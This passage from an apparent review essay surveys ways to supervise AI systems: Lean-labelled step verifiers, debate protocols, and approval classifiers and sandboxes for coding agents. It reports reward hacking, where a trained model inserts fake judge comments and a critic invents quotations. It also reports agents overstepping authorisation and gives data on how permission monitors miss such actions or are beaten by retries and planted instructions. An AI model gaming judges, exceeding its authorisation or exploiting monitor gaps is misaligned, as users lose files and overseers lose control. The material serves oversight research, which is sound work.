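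In the same paper, Bastounis and his co-authors found mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They say that Lean has not checked the written lemma, but they do not say that the lemma is wrong.

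They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers arbitrarily ambiguous text, so we can conclude little from it about a carefully written paper. Someone who only wants to use the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but someone who wants to reuse a lemma or train a model on the written reasoning needs a check on the individual written steps.

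### Using Lean to label written steps

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tried to get such a check by making a model write every step twice. They started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, and built their training data as follows:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary prose with the Lean code that carries it out. The model never sees Lean's response, because it would then repair its mistakes, and the researchers wanted to keep them.
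2. Lean checks the code. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".
3. A second model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It has one chance to repair faulty code, which Lean then checks again.
4. If Lean accepts the whole proof, the second model checks that the prose matches the code. The researchers discard proofs where the two disagree.

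In one proof, step 5 was an unjustified claim that an operation leaves an element *x* unchanged. Lean rejected the step, so steps 1 to 4 were labelled correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 steps, all labelled automatically.

The "correct" labels seem much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lean can reject a sound step because the code calls the wrong library theorem or relies on an automatic routine for more than it can do. Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the steps rejected for these kinds of reasons to be sound, so the researchers removed the proofs with such failures.

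Many doubtful labels remained after filtering. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, "unjustified assumption" and "invalid inequality bound", Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. These two classes make up roughly half of the remaining errors. Opus 5 is a model and may have missed some real gaps, and the samples are small, but many of the steps labelled incorrect are probably fine. Lean's check of the code was exact, and the mistakes arose in deciding whether a failure in the code meant an error in the prose.

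Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label steps from the prose alone. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same method and the same number of updates. The tests use different scoring rules, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Untrained model | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
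|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (the researchers' own) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| *Hard2Verify* | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (finding the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| *ProcessBench* | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The results on *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench are the most convincing, because LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data. A model can score well on LeanPRM-Bench partly by learning patterns specific to that process, including its labelling mistakes. The researchers did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from an AI judge. The gains may therefore come partly from training on proofs rather than from how the proofs were labelled, since PRM800K contains mostly short problems with a final answer.

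On *ProcessBench*, the Lean labels brought almost no improvement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is mainly because the two follow different conventions. Their labels mark a true step as incorrect if it lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. In a longer training run, the verifier increasingly flagged steps before the one that *ProcessBench* marks as the first error, which fits this explanation. But a verifier would do the same if it had learned from sound steps wrongly labelled incorrect, and the researchers have not checked the early flags to see which explanation is right.

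A verifier trained on Lean's labels is less exact than Lean. In one proof, the model had written an algebraic identity with the wrong coefficient. Lean rejected it, but a verifier from the longer run accepted the entire proof. When the main verifier had to pick one of 16 olympiad proofs, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Much larger commercial models with no special training scored far higher on IMO-GradingBench, between 80.7 and 85.4.

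Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a different approach, FoVer, by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues. FoVer trains process reward models on reasoning already written in formal notation, then tests whether they can judge ordinary prose. The labels come from Isabelle, another proof assistant, and from Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. This avoids having to trust that a piece of code matches the sentence it represents, but the models have to apply what they learned to a kind of text they never trained on.

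### Proving that software does not crash

A formal proof can also be about a computer program, in which case the proved statement describes what the program may do on every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers at the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

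The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, so the researchers did not have to write a description of what each library is for. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but Claude had to prove that the test would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input below 64 MB. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof assistant. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

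The guarantee for the 123 verified libraries covers only 239 starting points, and only code compiled for RISC-V processors running in a mathematical model of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A function that no test calls remains unproved. The same library compiled for an ordinary laptop is also unproved, because a compiler can introduce faults.

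The main limitation is that a library can be wrong without crashing. A date library that ignores leap years would pass a check that only rules out crashes. Claude proved something stronger for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, by showing that it follows the published standard. Most software has no standard precise enough for such a proof.

### Checking claims against known facts

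A program can check parts of an argument even if nobody can turn the whole argument into a formal proof. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They first trained models to write their analysis in a fixed format, with sentences such as "It captures the pawn on f4" and "Black's win rate is about 87.03%". A simple program could then pick out each claim. It checked captures against the rules of chess, and checked winning chances and likely continuations against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than the models.

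During reinforcement learning, the models earned a reward for choosing the best move and a further reward for true claims. The second reward gave more weight to whichever kind of claim a model was getting wrong most. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for the move only | Rewarded for claims too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
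| Average error in stated winning chances | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Recommended the move it had rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the move made the model play chess much better but made its analysis much worse. In more than a quarter of positions, it recommended a move that was not the best by its own figures. Rewarding true claims repaired the analysis without making the moves worse. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in primary-school mathematics, where a program can redo each sum.

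This is good evidence that a model's stated reasoning can deteriorate when training rewards only the final answer, and that checks that take little compute can prevent it. But the method needs a reliable source of facts to check each claim against, and where an engine like Stockfish already exists, the model's analysis is seldom needed. The checks also assess each claim separately, so a model could earn the full reward by making true claims that had no influence on its choice of move.

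Programs can also check some of an agent's steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds agents from small components, each with a *contract*, a condition that its output must meet. A program can confirm that a tool call names a real tool and supplies values of the right types, or that text supposedly copied from a document appears there. One component explains terms in a request by inserting entries from a fixed dictionary. A program checks that the component invented nothing and dropped nothing, but cannot check that it chose the terms that needed explaining.

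### Reasoning with no formal statement to check

Formal checking works best where people have already agreed on exactly what counts as correct. No such agreement exists for much of the reasoning that people want to supervise.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. A messaging service that shows one customer another customer's messages may never crash, so a proof that it doesn't crash would not reveal the fault. Once someone has written down who may read what, a machine can check the code against that rule, but it can't detect that a rule is missing.

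Claims about the world depend on assumptions that a formal proof cannot check. For example, a forecast might say that a tax will cut petrol use by 10% because drivers respond to prices in a certain way. A proof assistant can confirm that the 10% follows from the assumed response, but deciding whether drivers will respond that way takes data and judgement. The proof could even mislead readers by making the conclusion look more certain than the assumption behind it.

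Other tasks may have no fact to check. For example, whether a summary keeps the important points depends on what its reader needs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* excludes summarising and open-ended writing for this reason, and uses learned components to judge whether a plan covers everything a user asked for.

In the branch-deletion example, a program could confirm that every branch matching the agent's pattern had gone 90 days without a change, but not that the programmer meant 90 days by "old" or meant to include the shared server. The programmer could settle both points in advance by asking the agent to "delete my local branches with no changes for 90 days". A program could then check every deletion against that request, and the programmer would only have to make sure the request was right.

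## Using debate to leave one disputed step for a human

Many long arguments have no formal statement for a program to check, so a person has to judge them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who wins. If the two systems can narrow a long disagreement to one step, the judge only has to check that step.

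### Finding one step among 1,024

Suppose an AI system goes through 1,024 expense claims, decides how much of each a research grant covers, and reports a total of $96,400. A second system, the critic, has done the same work and thinks the total is wrong. The first system states its running total at the halfway point. If the critic disputes that figure, there is an error in the first half. If the critic accepts it, the error must be in the second half. They then do the same with the half that contains the error:

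| Round | Claims in dispute | Running total stated | Critic's reply | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | $47,900 after claim 512 | Accepts | 512 |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | $71,350 after claim 768 | Disputes | 256 |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | $60,100 after claim 640 | Disputes | 128 |
| … | | | | |
| 10 | 587 and 588 | $55,020 after claim 587 | Disputes | 1 |

After ten rounds, the two systems disagree only about claim 587, a $140 taxi fare. They agree on the total before that claim, so the person just has to decide whether the grant covers the taxi. If a single claim were wrong, a random sample of ten would include it only about 1% of the time.

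A critic that objects to a correct total should lose, because the last remaining claim will also be correct. A person who judges 90% of such claims correctly will give the right verdict on the total 90% of the time, after one check instead of 1,024. The check also comes with a specific objection, which may hold a reviewer's attention better than a routine permission prompt. But the verdict now depends on one judgement, and a dishonest system will try to steer the dispute towards a claim that people tend to get wrong.

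### What the theory guarantees

The original proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped this assumption and proved that an honest debater can win with little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. If the first system writes out its whole argument, the critic can skip the halving and name the faulty step immediately.

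Earlier theorems show how one untrusted system can convince a much weaker checker that it did a long computation correctly, but the main ones fail when steps depend on human judgement instead of written rules. Debate avoids this problem by making two systems compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that need only one system.

Raters also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the first system predict how they would split. In their example, the system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the method. If the critic objects, raters look at that study, and the first system wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

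Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes a limit, *K*, on how much they can affect the answer. If every prediction is off by one percentage point, the chance of a given final answer changes by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². Ignoring constant factors, debate saves effort on a 1,024-step argument only if *K* is below about 32. With the constant factors in the published protocol, even a *K* of 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though this number does not grow with the length of the argument. A tighter proof could probably reduce it a lot.

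The result also assumes that the first system can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Both systems must predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements must be sound. The proof allows for random disagreement between raters but not for a mistake that most of them share.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human judgements for training. The systems still debate once they are in use, but no person takes part, and users trust the answer unless the critic objects. This would remove human approval from everyday work, as long as the critic stays as honest and capable as it was in training.

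### When neither side can find the error

The halving method works on the expense claims because the critic can recalculate any running total. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test proves that it does, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which is extremely hard. Splitting the range again doesn't help. If a critic has to guess at every split of a 1,024-step argument, it reaches the faulty step about 0.1% of the time, which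 is no better than checking one step at random.

A judge might find this particular argument suspicious, since testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by people's debates about physics questions, such as one about icebergs. They found that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats this.

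The judge can't reject an argument whenever the critic says it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the first system write out every step in a form people could check, so the critic can go through them one by one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written-out reasoning can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For example, a system that proposed a change to code would have to document how and why every part of it works.

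### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the critic's job so that it no longer has to find the error:

1. The first system, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The second, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further.
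4. The estimator gives probabilities for the new pieces. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for getting it wrong.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the protocol scores the estimator's probability against that judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false argument into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator puts the number of false subclaims at exactly one and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only slightly too low, so it gains very little. To gain more, it would have to be able to locate the error.

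The estimator can attack an honest prover's good argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it, so the protocol requires arguments to be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4. If each study's finding has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, that conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a *ρ* of 10.

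The protocol may reject a correct argument if the argument is not stable, but an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Even stable arguments may take a lot of computation to train on. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks by a factor of *ρ* at each level. If *ρ* is 4 and there are five levels of splitting, it averages 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in a round. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

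The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. The corrected theorem covers average rewards over many debates, so it gives a reason to expect that training will favour correct answers. It doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any one debate, and someone deciding whether to allow a particular deletion would need that guarantee.

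### Whether debate helps judges in practice

In the main experiments, a judge reads a short exchange and decides which side is right. This is simpler than these protocols because nobody narrows a long argument to one step. The experiments can show whether an opponent helps a judge, but not how much human checking the halving method would save.

Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but it often helped little when no information was hidden from the judge. This suggests that part of the benefit came from quoting evidence.

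Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of varying ability debate questions about common misconceptions, with other models as judges. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning judges over. The researchers also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were rated 400 points above its overseer on a chess-style scale, a lead that would normally win about 91% of games. Debate had the highest estimated success rate of the four kinds of oversight studied, at 51.7%. However, a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeded in the other three.

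A better test of debate is whether it helps more than a simpler aid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its own answer without opposition. Weaker models judged answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. The table gives debate's gain over consultancy on a 100-point score that counts correct and incorrect answers equally. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

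| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

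In the last two pairs, the judges often repeated the critic's objection without checking it, and the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers. Five pairs are too few to tell which problem mattered more. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's opening message did as well as those who read the whole debate, so the independent critique was useful but the rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

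People have gained from debate too, although they remained unreliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The participants were chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only slightly above chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3% but takes more human time per question.

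Replacing those people with weaker AI models gave inconsistent results. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company would have to test its own judge before letting it settle disputes.

Debaters can also win by exploiting judges' cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side's arguments exploited such a bias. Among the 188 verdicts that were not based on inconsistencies in the debate, 63% favoured that side. The few judges who alluded to the bias in their comments chose that side about as often as those who noticed nothing wrong.

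### Training with an opponent

An opponent may help more during training, when a model has time to learn its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

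The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on known answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline is more useful, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers set a limit of at most 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded it. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first player reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Rebuttals had made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, however, who worked with models that were not being trained.

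The judge in these experiments had to decide whether the final answer was correct, which made the critic less useful. Even after the critic found a real flaw, the answer could still be right, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which Kenton and colleagues note is much harder than confirming a single error.

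## Automatic approval of an agent's actions

Coding tools combine fixed rules with an approval classifier, because a debate before each command would be too slow for an agent that runs hundreds an hour. Anthropic has published the design and error rates of its version, Claude Code's auto mode.

### One command in auto mode

An agent asked to "clean up old branches" starts by listing the branches on the shared server. Claude Code allows this without review, as it does for actions that only read information. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. Anthropic's documentation lists some exceptions, including the files that hold the repository's history and the agent's own settings.

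The agent then issues the command to delete the branches. Claude Code first checks the command against any permission rules the user has written, which can allow a command, deny it or require a prompt for the user's approval. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one covering every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

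If no rule decides whether the command can run, it goes to the classifier, a language model that works in two stages. The first stage is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic gives this deletion as an example of what auto mode should block.

The agent receives the refusal along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask whether the user meant the server too. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Unattended runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended them at this limit, but according to the current documentation it now blocks the action and lets the agent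 keep working.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. It removes tool output because a web page or file may contain text that someone planted to redirect the agent, and that text could also mislead the classifier. A separate check scans tool output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

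Anthropic also tested giving the classifier different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool output made it worse at judging overeager actions. Given only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding tool output from the classifier can remove information it needs to judge an action. In the branch example, the classifier never reads the list of branches, so it can't check whether the ones in the delete command are old. It can only tell that the user didn't name them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) measured the effect of this missing information with requests to cancel computing jobs. The requests stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, but the cancel command often contained only a job number. A range of models approved 60% of the cancellations that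 broke the rule without tool output, and 4% with it.

Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier selected facts. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and reports the result to the classifier. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, found weaknesses in the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This seems a sensible compromise, because it is harder for an agent to distort facts collected by a program than to distort its own account of them.

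### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so its current rates may differ.

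In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated one approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

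When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier stops 83 of the 100 and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 99,900, or about 400 harmless actions, so only about one block in six is correct. A person who had to rule on every block would soon learn to expect harmless commands. Auto mode avoids this by returning each refusal to the agent, which usually has to retry once after a wrong block.

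The fast filter alone would stop 93 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would also block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would avoid about 8,100 of those wrong blocks but would let about ten more dangerous actions through. As with the threshold for escalating a step to a person, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage those ten could do.

Retries also give an agent more chances to have an overreaching action approved. If it tried three versions of the same action, each with an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one would be approved 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks the first version will often block the others, but the risk is still a good reason to pause after repeated blocks. Harmless work should rarely reach the limits by chance, since at a 0.4% false alarm rate, twenty wrong blocks would take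 about 5,000 actions. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

### When the request is unclear

Auto mode did much worse when Ji and colleagues tested it on their 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, letting through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. For example, when the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. Among the actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

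Yang and colleagues used the same requests to find out why checkers fail. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved the deletion. According to the benchmark's answer key, the user had meant only their own files, but the request didn't say so.

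This was typical. Of the 143 unauthorised actions that the agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. A person who hadn't written the request would have had no way of knowing the rule either. The researchers then added one statement to each request, such as a limit to files in a certain project that belonged to a certain person, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

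| | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With the limit stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the table doesn't rank the products. Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 unauthorised actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs.

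Stronger models didn't solve the problem. A more capable checker in Codex approved 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 77 for the standard one. In Claude Code, a stronger model reduced the number of unauthorised actions approved from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

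Stating the limit also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added statements, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar result from another benchmark, where removing the sentence that stated what the agent could do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%.

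A clear request may therefore prevent more overreach than a better checker. But Yang and colleagues wrote their statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete. Ordinary users may not think of a limit until an agent has crossed it. A tool could ask the user about the limit first, but the researchers didn't measure how often it would need to.

Even clear limits didn't make the checkers fully reliable. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations for almost all of these approvals mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Approving an action on those grounds may be reasonable when nobody has set a limit, but in this run the user had set one.

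### Auto mode compared with manual approval

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other level of severity the company tested.

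These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose auto mode makes no difference, and 10,000 sessions of each kind include 50 with serious harm. If the systems flag 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would still be about 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the systems more to flag.

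Users also choose their mode. The Gusto engineer checks every call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, so he does his riskiest work under manual approval. If others do the same, manual approval will look more dangerous than it is. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer for typical users, but it can't show how much safer. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm in all their sessions would give a much better estimate.

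Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck reports that a manager at one of its customers, the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't want the agent to communicate with other people for him.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

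A *sandbox* does part of this by having the operating system restrict which files and servers a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex normally runs in a sandbox with no network access and can usually reach only the current project. Enforcing these limits doesn't require interpreting what the user meant. With the network off, the branch deletion fails because the command can't reach the server.

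In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that one of its models had unexpectedly deleted users' files. According to the explanation Willison quotes, this most often happened when users had turned off both the sandbox and automatic review, and the model deleted their home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. A sandbox that let the model change only a project stored outside the home folder would have prevented this. It wouldn't prevent an agent from ruining the project itself, because the agent needs to be able to change those files.

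Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability must be configured, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. Users who get tired of this may turn the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a compromise for the company's own staff, a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

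Permission rules are narrower, but a rule that denies a command in Claude Code applies even when the user has switched off all other checks. Such a rule is also more dependable than telling the agent "don't push". The classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block a push, but Claude Code can drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation to save space.

However, a rule matches the text of a command, not its meaning. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares developers' security instructions for Claude Code with its built-in controls. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, no rule can enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires inspecting a file's contents.

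In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent decides whether it may take an action outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720.

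In OpenAI's test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because Anthropic used real cases.

Auto-review gives its reviewer model more information than auto mode does. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer normally gets tool output and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up but rarely does. The extra information should help it identify what a command affects, but also exposes it to planted text and the agent's arguments.

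The table shows how the main controls would treat the branch deletion:

| Control | What the decision depends on | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | Which files and servers the command can reach | It fails, whatever the user meant |
| Deny rule | The text of the command | It fails if the text matches the rule |
| Auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The classifier should block it, because the request was vague |
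| Auto-review | The sandbox, then a reviewer that also reads tool output | The reviewer weighs the user's intent against the possible damage |

Anthropic commissioned a test of how well the two products resist planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so nearly all of the difference came from the models. Auto-review made a bigger measurable difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's agent without it.

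Neither company presents its checker as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Whether a permitted action is right

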